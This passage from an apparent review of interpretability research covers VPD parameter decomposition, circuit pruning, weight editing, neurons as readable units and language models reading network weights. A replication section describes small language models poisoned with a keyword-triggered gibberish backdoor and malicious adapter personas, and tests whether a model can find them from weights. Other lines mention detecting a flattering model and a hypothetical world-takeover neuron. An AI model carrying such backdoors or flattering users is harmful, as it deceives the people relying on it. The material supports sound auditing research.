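| "his", adversarial | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six subcomponents are enough by themselves to predict "her". With only these six running, the model also predicts "her" after the slightly different "The lady lost", with a probability of 0.895, although random masks lower this to 0.275.

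Under adversarial masks, however, the six-part graph fails completely. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents support "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the only possible words are "her" and "his", and three parts affect their scores:

- Part A adds 3 to the score of "her".
- Part B adds 5 to the score of "his".
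- Part C subtracts 5 from the score of "his".

With parts A, B and C all on, "her" scores 3 and the other word scores 0, so "her" gets a probability of 0.95. Part A alone gives the same scores, so plain pruning can drop B and C. But with A and B on and C off, the other word scores 5, and the probability of "her" falls to 0.12. A graph has to include C if its prediction must hold whichever of the remaining parts are on or off.

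The example may also explain why the large graphs give "her" and "his" a probability of 1.000, far above the original model's. Pruning for "her" can remove B, because doing so only makes "her" more likely. With only A and C running, the scores are 3 and −5, and "her" gets a probability of 0.9997. The large graphs may likewise keep the parts that suppress other words and drop the parts that support those words.

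The two graphs for "her" differ in size partly because the penalty on importance was about eleven times as heavy for the six-part graph as for the 150-part graph. A heavier penalty leaves fewer subcomponents, so plain pruning with the lighter penalty might have kept more than six.

### What changes with a prince

Adversarial pruning leaves 160 subcomponents for "The prince lost his crown". Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 also appear in the prince graph at the same position. As expected, the subcomponents that carried femaleness in the princess graph are absent.

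Plain pruning again leaves six subcomponents on two routes. One route starts at "lost" and uses two of the verb-related subcomponents from the larger princess graph. The other starts at "prince" and runs through layer 0 and layer 3 attention, as the femaleness route does, but uses four different subcomponents. These four respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones.

The team then ran the princess sentence using only the prince's six subcomponents, and the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts male pronouns unless something contradicts this.

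The swap is weak evidence that the model defaults to "his". The team selected these six subcomponents because they produce "his", and most of them respond to both sexes, so getting "his" is unsurprising whatever the full model does. The earlier ablation is better evidence because the full model switched to "his" when it lost a single subcomponent, but that was only one noun in one sentence. Testing many female nouns, along with the reverse swap, would show whether the default is general.

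### Closing an angle bracket

The third prompt is "< u , v >", a piece of mathematical notation. After "v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The graph for this prompt has 158 subcomponents, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar symbols.

To get the right answer, the model has to move information from "<" to "v", three positions later. The graph suggests the following route:

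- In layer 1, "v" attends to "<" through two of the behaviours described in the previous section, attention to recent tokens and attention to syntax boundaries. Eight value subcomponents at "<" carry information about the bracket, some of it specific to angle brackets.
- In layer 2, two query subcomponents at "v" look for an opening bracket or similar symbol. They respond partly to what layer 1 has just delivered, so the two layers work at least partly in sequence.
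- The MLPs in layers 2 and 3 turn this information into a prediction. The strongest influences on ">" are L3.MLP.down:1414 and L2.MLP.down:1560.
- In layer 3, attention seems to add little. It draws on "u" and "<" as part of its general attention to recent tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues checked several of these steps by removing subcomponents from the original model:

| Removed | Probability of ">" |
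|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| L3.MLP.down:1414 | 0.158 |
| L2.MLP.down:1560 | 0.243 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| Layer 1 attention outputs at "v" | 0.015 |
| Layer 2 attention outputs at "v" | 0.02 |
| Layer 3 attention outputs, except L3.Attn.o:806 | 0.498 |

Without the two MLP subcomponents, the model shifts probability to other closing symbols such as ")". It still seems to represent that something is open, but not what. Removing the layer 2 attention outputs has a similar effect, raising the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075.

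The two MLP subcomponents appear to contribute to the score of ">" almost independently. Removing the first divides the odds of ">" by 6.4, and removing the second divides them by 3.8. If their effects on the score added together, removing both would divide the odds by about 24, and the measured figure is 25. The team also found strong arrows from the layer 2 subcomponent to the layer 3 MLP and suggests that the two partly act in sequence. The close match between 24 and 25 suggests that this link matters little here, though several effects could also cancel out.

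The layer 1 result is harder to interpret. With the layer 1 outputs removed, the model's top prediction is the end of the text, with a probability of only 0.056, so the model no longer strongly favours a bracket or any other token. The removal may have disrupted the model's general representation of the context, and not just its information about "<".

Removing one layer 3 subcomponent, L3.Attn.o:806, destroys the prediction, probably because many later subcomponents depend on it to keep activations at their usual size. The team doesn't think this subcomponent does any sophisticated computation. VPD has difficulty with parts like this. In a reply on their forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position.

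After just one item, "< u", the model's top prediction is ">", with a probability of 0.119, and the graph for that prediction looks similar. After the comma, the model doesn't predict a closing bracket, presumably because a comma means that another item will follow.

### Are small circuits elsewhere misleading?

Plain pruning reduces the bracket graph from 158 subcomponents to 14. The small graph again makes the right prediction by itself but fails under adversarial masks. Based on these cases, Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects any method that finds small circuits by masking without an adversary, which would include a large fraction of published work on circuits.

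The bracket prompt gives the best evidence that simple masks can mislead. The main route the team traces through the 14-part graph runs from layer 0 to layer 2 attention, without using layer 1 attention. When the team removed the layer 1 attention outputs from the 158-part graph, using the importances as masks, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1.000. This suggests that layer 1 attention isn't needed. Yet an ordinary ablation, which removes those outputs from the original model, lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.015. Some of that drop may be general disruption, but the simple masks clearly gave the wrong impression. The penalty was twice as heavy for the small graph, a smaller difference than for the pronoun prompt, so settings are less likely to explain why the two graphs differ in size.

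The team also makes a weaker argument, that plainly pruned graphs are unfaithful because they often predict the right token better than the original model does. Adversarially pruned graphs do this too. For "her", the six-part graph's probability of 0.895 is closer to the original model's 0.586 than the 150-part graph's 1.000 is. Both kinds of pruning reward a high probability for the right token, so both can be expected to overshoot. Repeating the comparison with the team's alternative loss, which uses KL divergence to match the model's full set of predictions at one position, would remove that incentive.

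The adversarial test also favours the larger graphs, because their pruning included the same four-step search, while pruning the small graphs involved no search. Comparing both on a longer search would be more informative, because the full decomposition gets much worse as the search continues and the 150-part graph might fail too.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to other methods. Earlier mask-learning methods usually find one mask for a whole set of examples, according to the team's survey of related work, while each graph here needs to work for only one token in one sentence. A mask that has to work on a thousand sentences is much less likely to succeed by accident. Earlier methods also often mask whole neurons or attention heads, which may cancel one another's effects more or less than VPD's subcomponents do. Some replace a unit's activation with its average instead of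 removing it, which leaves the rest of the model in a more normal state.

As of October 2026, no outside group seems to have tested the conclusion directly. A test could take well-known published circuits, leave random subsets of the excluded parts on, then search for the most damaging subsets. If the circuits still work with many random subsets and fail only after a long search, the criticism would be less serious than if they fail almost at once. The six-part graph for "her" did well under random masks (0.969), so random tests alone would have missed its weakness.

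### When a sufficient circuit is good enough

A small circuit can still be useful if researchers claim only that it is sufficient, meaning it can produce the output when everything else is off. The six-part graph for "her" contained the main subcomponents on the two strongest routes, with far less to read. It also led the team to L3.Attn.o:281, whose role they could then confirm by removing it from the full model. Sufficiency seems a reasonable goal for finding candidates to test.

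This isn't enough to show that the rest of the model is irrelevant to the prediction. Researchers need that stronger claim to combine explanations of several predictions, or to delete a behaviour without side effects like those Vigouroux and Sharkey found in their Python experiment.

The stronger claim is also hard to support. Even with the 150-part graph, a four-step search lowers the probability from the original 0.586 to 0.443, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the graph misses some of the relevant computation. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed threshold for calling a graph faithful. It would help if researchers always reported how a circuit performs under each kind of mask, as this team does, instead of just calling it "the circuit" for a task.

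### What the arrows leave out

Even a perfectly faithful attribution graph would not fully describe the computation. One can't calculate the model's output from the graph, because an arrow shows how much influence a part had but not the rule by which the part exerted it.

Take a target that depends on two sources, *a* and *b*, which both have a value of 2. Suppose the rule is

max(0, *a* + *b* − 3)

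The target's value is 1, and the gradient for each source is 1, so each arrow gets an attribution of 2. A second rule, *a* + *b* − 3 with no lower limit, gives the same value and the same two arrows. But removing *a* changes the target to 0 under the first rule and to −1 under the second, a difference the graph doesn't show. Under the first rule, removal lowers the target by only 1, so the attribution of 2 overstates the effect.

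Attention can produce larger errors in the opposite direction, as it could with APD's attributions. Suppose a head attends to two positions whose attention scores are equal except that a subcomponent adds 7 to one of them. That position gets 99.9 percent of the attention. Removing the subcomponent's contribution would lower this share to 50 percent, but the attribution method predicts a drop of only about 0.6 percentage points. Such errors affect only the arrows here, since the pruning relies on masks, whereas in APD they affected the choice of parts.

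To turn a graph into an explanation, researchers would have to work out the rule behind each arrow. This should be fairly easy for queries, keys, values and the first MLP matrix, because their inputs are sums of earlier contributions, apart from a rescaling step. It is harder for the second MLP matrix and the attention output matrix, because neurons or attention patterns come between them and the earlier contributions. In principle, one subcomponent's effect on a neuron could depend on all the others that feed into that neuron.

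Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to hope that the parts of a model used for unrelated tasks usually don't interact much. If a model uses the same MLP layer to look up the city of the Eiffel Tower and to do arithmetic with months, interactions between the two tasks would cause errors, so training should discourage them. To check, the team roughly measured interaction by multiplying how much two subcomponents' weights overlap on the same neurons by how often both are important with large readings on the same token. They found signs that the interactions are simpler than the worst case, but they say this is far from definitive. Subcomponents that are important on nearly every token probably interact with almost everything.

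### Turning smiles into surprise

If researchers understand what a subcomponent does, they should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the second MLP matrix of layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They tried to change one of them, L2.MLP.down:2359, labelled "punctuation marks starting an emoticon", so that the model would complete every emoticon with "o", as in the surprised face ":o".

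A simple rule such as "always write 'o' after a colon" wouldn't work, because most colons don't start an emoticon. The edit therefore leaves the read direction alone, so that the subcomponent still detects the same situations, and changes only what it writes. If *d* is the direction that raises the score of "o", scaled to length one, the new matrix is

*W*′ = *W* − (*u* + *α d*) *v*ᵀ

This replaces the old part, *u v*ᵀ, with −*α d v*ᵀ. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's readings are negative when it detects an emoticon. For example, with a reading of −2 and *α* = 3, the subcomponent now adds −3 × −2 = 6 units along *d*, which makes "o" more likely.

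The paper is inconsistent about this step. Its main text and equation describe replacing the write direction, but its figure captions describe adding the direction for "o" to the existing one. With addition, the subcomponent would still make ordinary emoticons more likely. If the captions are taken literally, adding a positive multiple would also make "o" less likely, because the readings are negative. A later Goodfire post, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, describes the edit as rewriting the write direction, which also suggests replacement. I haven't checked the released code, which should show which edit was used.

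For comparison, the team trained LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters on the same matrix. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trainable matrix to fixed weights. One set of adapters was trained on 10 examples and another on 947. Each example contained an emoticon's first character and the 20 tokens on either side. The training loss favoured predicting "o" after that character and penalised changes to the predictions on the other tokens.

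The team then compared how likely each method made "o" with how much it changed other predictions. They measured these side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens on either side and on general text:

| Comparison with the manual edit | Side effects on surrounding tokens | Side effects on general text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 examples | LoRA better | Manual edit better |
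| LoRA, 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

The manual edit works, but ordinary fine-tuning does better once it has enough examples. The edit outperforms only the LoRA trained on 10 examples, and only on general text. The LoRAs have some advantage on the measure for surrounding tokens because they were trained on it.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted only to them. But this was also the first editing technique they tried. Layer 3 comes after the edited layer, so the new direction also passes through it and may cause some of the side effects there. A direction chosen to avoid disturbing layer 3 might work better.

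The test also gives little evidence about whether the edit affects every emoticon. The team measured success only on tokens where the chosen subcomponent was active, so any emoticons it missed wouldn't count against the edit. There may be some, since the same matrix contains five other emoticon subcomponents. A list of emoticons collected without using the decomposition would be a fairer test. The LoRAs' training examples also came from the decomposition, so the LoRA results don't show what fine-tuning would achieve without it.

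### Removing German with one number

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reports a more successful edit of the same model. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German text while preserving its English. The author first selected 16 subcomponents related to German and trained only how strongly each one acts. Most of these subcomponents' labels referred to foreign languages in general. The author then kept only L3.Attn.v:513, the one subcomponent whose label mentioned German and no other language, so training adjusted a single number.

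That raised the loss on German to 10.83, which is what a model would get by giving every token an equal probability, and raised the loss on English by less than 0.1. Training needed only four tokens of German text, while LoRA adapters on all 24 matrices needed 32 to do as well. In the best solutions, the number became negative, which reversed the subcomponent's effect.

The four-token figure makes the method seem to need less data than it does, as the author points out. A fair count would also include the large amount of German the decomposition had already processed and the German examples a language model had read to write the labels.

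The training data was meant to protect everything except German, but by mistake it protected only English. The LoRAs and the edit with 16 subcomponents often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian as well. The edit with one subcomponent left French and Spanish almost unharmed. A LoRA restricted to the same matrix still damaged all three languages, so the one-subcomponent edit's advantage doesn't come only from the choice of matrix.

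Even the one-subcomponent edit hurt performance on Italian. Claude investigated at the author's request and found that the subcomponent was not purely German. The label was good enough to improve the edit, but not to predict all of its effects. Making the edit revealed the error in the label, which reading the label alone would not have done.

A commenter asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have worked as well, since it would have seen as much German. The author replied that it would be difficult to compare the two directly, because an autoencoder's directions describe activations and don't correspond to particular weights. One could subtract a German direction from the activations instead, but the author hadn't tried this.

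## Other ways to find readable units in weights

VPD has to learn its parts, which requires a large predictor, hand tuning and an adversarial search, and the finished decomposition is only partly robust to that search. Some researchers now argue that a network's neurons are already readable parts, which would make the task simpler. Others train networks whose weights are easier to analyse, or give a network's weights to a strong language model and ask it what they do.

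### The case for neurons

A neuron in an MLP layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result along a fixed direction. Interpretability researchers first tried to interpret individual neurons, but largely gave up because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition.

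Nick Cammarata helped propose that explanation but rejects it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published on 15 October 2026 and calls a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, the company that developed VPD.

When Cammarata looked at the cat and car neuron again, he decided that it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he later revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

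He calls the general pattern recursive generalization. As a neuron develops, it gains new meanings related to its original one, and those can lead to further meanings. One language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The meanings look unrelated only to someone who hasn't seen the steps between them.

The V shape is the more convincing example because it predicts which new pictures will activate the neuron, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. Someone who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" wouldn't expect it to respond to "do it yourself". In that case, recursive generalization explains afterwards why two meanings share a neuron, but it doesn't predict what else the neuron might respond to.

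Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had previously found almost no interpretable neurons. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. This counts against the explanation that neurons are hard to interpret because the model has too few of them, since the improved model has no more than the original. However, Cammarata himself judged which neurons were easy to interpret.

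### What the percentages count

In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, with a sampling margin of error of about four percentage points. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure progress, because the earlier one depended on what the automated tools of 2023 could label, while the new one is his own judgement about main meanings, made with much better AI tools.

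His other main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 32 billion parameters. The Substack writer thezvi quotes the results, in which roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input. One is a gate, which is either near zero or positive, and the other can have either sign. If the gate is 2 and the other reading is 3, the neuron adds 6 times its write direction. If the other reading is −3, it subtracts the same amount. The two poles can do different things, so the audit counts them separately.

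Counting poles gives a higher percentage than counting neurons would. If 90 percent of poles have one main function and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have one main function on each pole, and many of those would still have two functions in total. Counting poles is reasonable, and VPD's labels also allow for two functions with opposite signs, but the higher percentage is another reason not to compare the 90 percent with the 1.7.

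Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

Nanda also worries that even if researchers can work out some of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they have found everything. His example, as Hindustan Times reports it, is a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Knowing that a neuron has one main function may be enough for someone who wants to know what a model usually does, but it doesn't help much in finding rare dangerous behaviour, which could come from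 the neuron's other functions.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, appeared on 10 November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. They sort each neuron's behaviour into "modes", since a neuron can have more than one. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

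To measure sparsity, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer at each token and set the rest to zero. Their test model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has many groups of neurons called experts and uses only some of them on each token. They left unchanged an expert that is always in use. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, the loss rose by 2.9 percent.

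inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that all these sparsity figures come from one model. This critic applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number of neurons rose about twentyfold, however, so a prediction by the largest model involves far more neurons to read, even though they make up a smaller fraction of the total.

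These tests show how many neurons a prediction needs, but not whether the neurons mean anything. To find out, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about password-cracking software and on one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the evangelist. An automatically generated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name.

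Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The first finding applies only to what neurons write. A neuron that writes "John" on unrelated prompts may have an output that is easy to understand and still be hard to predict from the input.

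Facts are still spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong. Most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact, so facts are easier to read than to remove.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Although neurons take no training to find, they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

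Researchers can also draw attribution graphs with neurons as the nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study associated with the research lab Transluce, reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the entries of sparse autoencoders, and uses gradients to trace circuits through them. If the result holds generally, it removes one of the main practical reasons for training a dictionary. The previous section's cautions about gradients and small circuits apply to neurons too, because they concern the tracing method rather than the choice of units.

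### Networks built to be read

Another approach is to train models to have readable weights. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* does this by training models in which most of the weights are forced to be exactly zero. Neuronpedia, a site for browsing the internal units of models, lists the paper among its releases.

The benefit is that each neuron has fewer connections. A neuron in the 67-million-parameter model reads from all 768 numbers in the residual stream. If only one weight in a hundred were nonzero, it would read from about eight. A researcher could then list everything that affects the neuron, and two parts with no path between them couldn't interfere. Unlike VPD, which looks for a sparse description of a dense network, this approach makes the network itself sparse.

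Each unit in a sparse model can do less, and the model needs more units to hold the same number of nonzero weights. Ordinary hardware benefits little from zeros scattered through a matrix. The method also does not explain existing dense models.

Bilinear models change the nonlinear step instead. A bilinear neuron multiplies two readings of the input, like the gated neurons above but with no further nonlinearity on the gate. Its output is

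*y* = (*a* · *x*)(*b* · *x*)

This makes it possible to analyse the layer from its weights alone. Take *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0, 1), so that *y* = *x*₁*x*₂. The same function is

*y* = ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²

For the input (3, 5), this gives 16 − 1 = 15, as expected. The second form shows that the output rises when the two inputs agree and falls when they differ. This follows from algebra, so it holds for every input and requires no data or test runs. The same procedure works for a whole layer. For any output direction, the layer's neurons combine into one symmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors are the input directions that independently raise or lower that output.

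Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen perpendicular to one another, so, like singular value decomposition, they can't separate mechanisms whose directions overlap. Attention is also an obstacle, because the exponentials in the softmax don't reduce to products and sums. A tensor-based transformer, which researchers can analyse algebraically from end to end, has to replace the softmax too.

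### Giving the weights to a language model

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his colleagues published a blog post on what they call weight-space programming. They gave the weights of small networks to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, and asked it to say what each network does, to repair a faulty one or to write a new one. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises the experiments, and a Russian news report, *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), gives further details of the repairs. These are the results most relevant to reading and editing:

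| Task | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the shape it draws | 3 diffusion models, 23,824 weights | 3 of 3 correct |
| Name the language it learned | 3 language models, 7.2 million weights | 6 of 6 attempts correct |
| Find the attention heads that copy text | The same 3 language models | Exact list for all 3 |
| Repair a driving policy | 171,664 weights | Success in all 1,024 test episodes |
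| Stop endless repetition | Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 score up from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve mathematics | Gemma 3 270M | No significant gain |
| Spot a flattering model from weights only | Gemma 3 270M | 0 of 4 |
| The same, with a tool for viewing attention | Gemma 3 270M | 3 of 3 pairs |

Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, attracted the most attention. The model repeated itself until it reached its length limit on 93 percent of its answers to the MATH-500 test. Astra traced the repetition to a direction in layers 15 and 19 and adjusted it, changing 131,072 of about 800 million weights, or 0.016 percent. Afterwards, 33.1 percent of answers reached the limit.

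Astra probably didn't make Qwen better at mathematics. The share of answers that finished rose by about 60 percentage points and the score by about 40, so the extra finished answers could account for the whole gain. Astra's failure on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, also suggests this. Ordinary mistakes in algebra and arithmetic had no single local cause for Astra to correct.

The figure of 0.016 percent is also a limited measure of the repair's complexity, because it counts changed entries and a simple edit can change many of them. The edit that removed German from the 67-million-parameter model adjusted a single number, but that number scales a rank-one matrix with 589,824 entries, about 0.9 percent of the model's weights. By this measure, the German edit is more than fifty times as large as the Qwen repair. The number of directions an edit changes would be a better measure of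 its complexity.

It's also unclear how much of the repair came from reading weights, because Astra could run Python and test Qwen on training problems. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. In that paper's experiment, the language model couldn't run code or query the network. The paper describes the model's performance as local arithmetic combined with prior expectations, not as tracing how a signal passes through the weights.

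### The Alan Turing Institute's replication

The day after the MIT post appeared, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day attempt to replicate it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the basic reading result. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game for all four of MIT's game-playing networks in all three runs. Both models did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so they weren't guessing when they read the original weights.

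The two models seem to have got most of this information from the first layer. Each game takes place on a ten-by-ten grid, and the prompt states which inputs represent the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, so each first-layer weight corresponds to a known square and kind of object. Plotting the size of these weights gives a rough map of the game, and a person can also see the paddle in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man on it.

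Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could read more than this map by training networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a hole and presses a "do nothing" button to hit the mole. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in every run, but incorrectly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them. In the second game, a spaceship fires at a falling asteroid that the player controls. Astra recovered the layout but never identified that the ship was firing. It did better on the third, a shooting game. In one run out of three, it inferred that "up" and "down" must fire shots, because the player never leaves the middle row.

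Goworek and colleagues next tried a task closer to a real safety audit. They trained small language models with 190 million weights, and poisoned some of them to produce gibberish after a particular keyword. Astra received the weights as plain text, with no way to run code, and had to pick the bad model out of each pair:

| Hidden problem | Correct choices | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
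| Poison mixed in throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poison added after training | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious persona in an adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Backdoor in an adapter | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two effort settings | Above 40% |

Astra could sometimes tell which model was suspicious, but it never found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour. In the easiest case, it noticed that some rare tokens showed signs of training only in the poisoned model, and it mistook those tokens for the trigger. The signs probably came from the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. Astra therefore identified the right model for the wrong reason, and an attack built differently might not leave that clue.

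Astra can also write working networks, which were much easier to read than trained ones. Its network for Breakout uses only 815 of 20,486 weights, many of them very large, so its units behave like on-off switches. Two language models each translated it into a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This readability doesn't carry over to ordinary networks, because Astra started with a rule-based strategy and converted it into weights. On handwritten digit recognition, which has no obvious rule, its networks averaged 49.6 percent accuracy, while a trained network of the same design reached 96.7 percent.

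Most of the replication's results come from one to five runs. The two families of language model under test also wrote most of the code, which nobody has independently reviewed. Other tests suggest similar boundaries, though. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested language models on 42 tasks and found that the best could read small networks but couldn't yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457. A single full-size attention matrix in the 67-million-parameter model has 589,824 weights.

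### If neurons are readable, why decompose?

The conflict between neurons and VPD is less direct than it first appears, because splitting a layer into neurons is itself a parameter decomposition. Let *w*ᵢ be the weights that neuron *i* reads with, and let *e*ᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. The first matrix of an MLP layer is then

*W* = *e*₁*w*₁ᵀ + *e*₂*w*₂ᵀ + … + *e*ₙ*w*ₙᵀ

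Each term has rank one and the sum is exact. A neuron whose activation is exactly zero also meets the strictest requirement, because removing all or part of it, alone or with others like it, changes nothing. But most neurons in language models have small but nonzero activations. Tigges and colleagues tested these weakly active neurons by turning them all off at once. Nobody seems to have searched for the combination whose removal does the most damage, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for VPD.

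VPD could have found this solution but didn't. Many of its subcomponents read one direction and write to a pattern of neurons, so VPD treats the pattern as the mechanism, rather than the single neuron as Cammarata does. VPD also doesn't divide the layers more finely than neurons do. The 67-million-parameter model has 12,288 neurons but only 9,972 alive subcomponents, including those in attention. In layer 1, 462 subcomponents cover both MLP matrices, compared with 3,072 neurons. Superposition suggests there should be more mechanisms than dimensions, but VPD found fewer in that layer. Its developers have doubts about how well that layer's decomposition worked.

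Within MLP layers, VPD mainly offers a shorter description of each prediction. It uses between 19 and 92 subcomponents per layer at a typical token, including those in attention. If the 67-million-parameter model needed the same share of its neurons as the smallest Gemma 3 model, it would use about 1,160 neurons per layer. The comparison favors VPD, which raises the loss by 8.5 percent rather than 2.9 percent and relies on a predictor that sees the whole text, but the gap is large enough that some of it would probably remain in a fair test.

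Neurons have a different advantage. Everyone who studies a given model gets the same ones, whereas reruns of VPD often find different subcomponents. The most reproducible transcoder features also tended to match single neurons, which gives some independent support to Cammarata's view that neurons are natural units.

There is much less conflict in attention, because the query, key, value and output matrices have no neurons. These matrices contain about a third of the weights that VPD decomposed. Even if Cammarata is entirely right about MLP layers, researchers still need some way to split attention. A mixed approach, with neurons in the MLP layers and learned subcomponents in attention, would be worth trying.

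A language model can read weights directly whether the units are neurons or subcomponents. Astra did best when the inputs had labels, and a decomposition could supply labelled parts deeper in a network, where raw weights have no labels. It would also give an auditor specific parts to remove and test. To help decide whether those parts should be neurons or subcomponents, researchers could put the neurons of the released 67-million-parameter model through the same random and adversarial removals as VPD's parts and compare the loss at equal sparsity.

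## From small models to large ones

As of December 2026, the 67-million-parameter model seems to be the largest language model that anyone has decomposed in full under VPD's four requirements. The largest open models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 15,000 times as many. Goodfire published a post in February 2026 on collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, but it doesn't seem to have published a decomposition of weights near that scale. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, the hackathon study that removed German, used the same 67-million-parameter model.

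### Larger models, looser requirements

Two other teams have decomposed larger models by dropping some of the requirements:

| Model | Decomposed | Method | Tested by removing unneeded parts in any combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67-million-parameter model | All 24 matrices, 28 million weights | VPD | Yes |
| GPT-2 small (124 million) | All 72 matrices, 85 million weights | ASPD | No |
| GPT-2 small | The same weights, stored as 48 matrices | SWD | No |
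| Qwen-3-8B | One attention matrix | ASPD and VPD | In VPD's training only |
| Qwen3.5-27B | One MLP matrix | SWD | No |

Cao and colleagues proposed activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) as a rival to VPD. For each matrix, a sparse autoencoder reads the residual stream and selects an average of 32 entries per token, each of which switches on one rank-one part. Training optimizes the selected parts to reproduce the matrix's output and the entries to reproduce the residual stream.

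That training does not make the parts sum to the original weights. ASPD therefore falls between parameter decomposition and a transcoder, and subtracting one of its parts from the original matrix may not remove anything the matrix contained. For example, if a matrix had a single weight of 2 and ASPD produced a part of 3, subtracting the part would leave −1.

The edits still worked fairly well. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting ASPD's parts was 6.7 times as well targeted as deleting random parts when the aim was to change one feature, and 11.1 times when it was to change several. The figures for VPD were 0.9 and 0.8. But the random baseline was very low, so even with ASPD, only about 5 percent of the total change in the single-feature test fell on the intended feature.

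The other method is sparse weight decomposition (SWD), from Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. It approximates a matrix as a product of two others that consist mostly of zeros:

*W* ≈ *A B*

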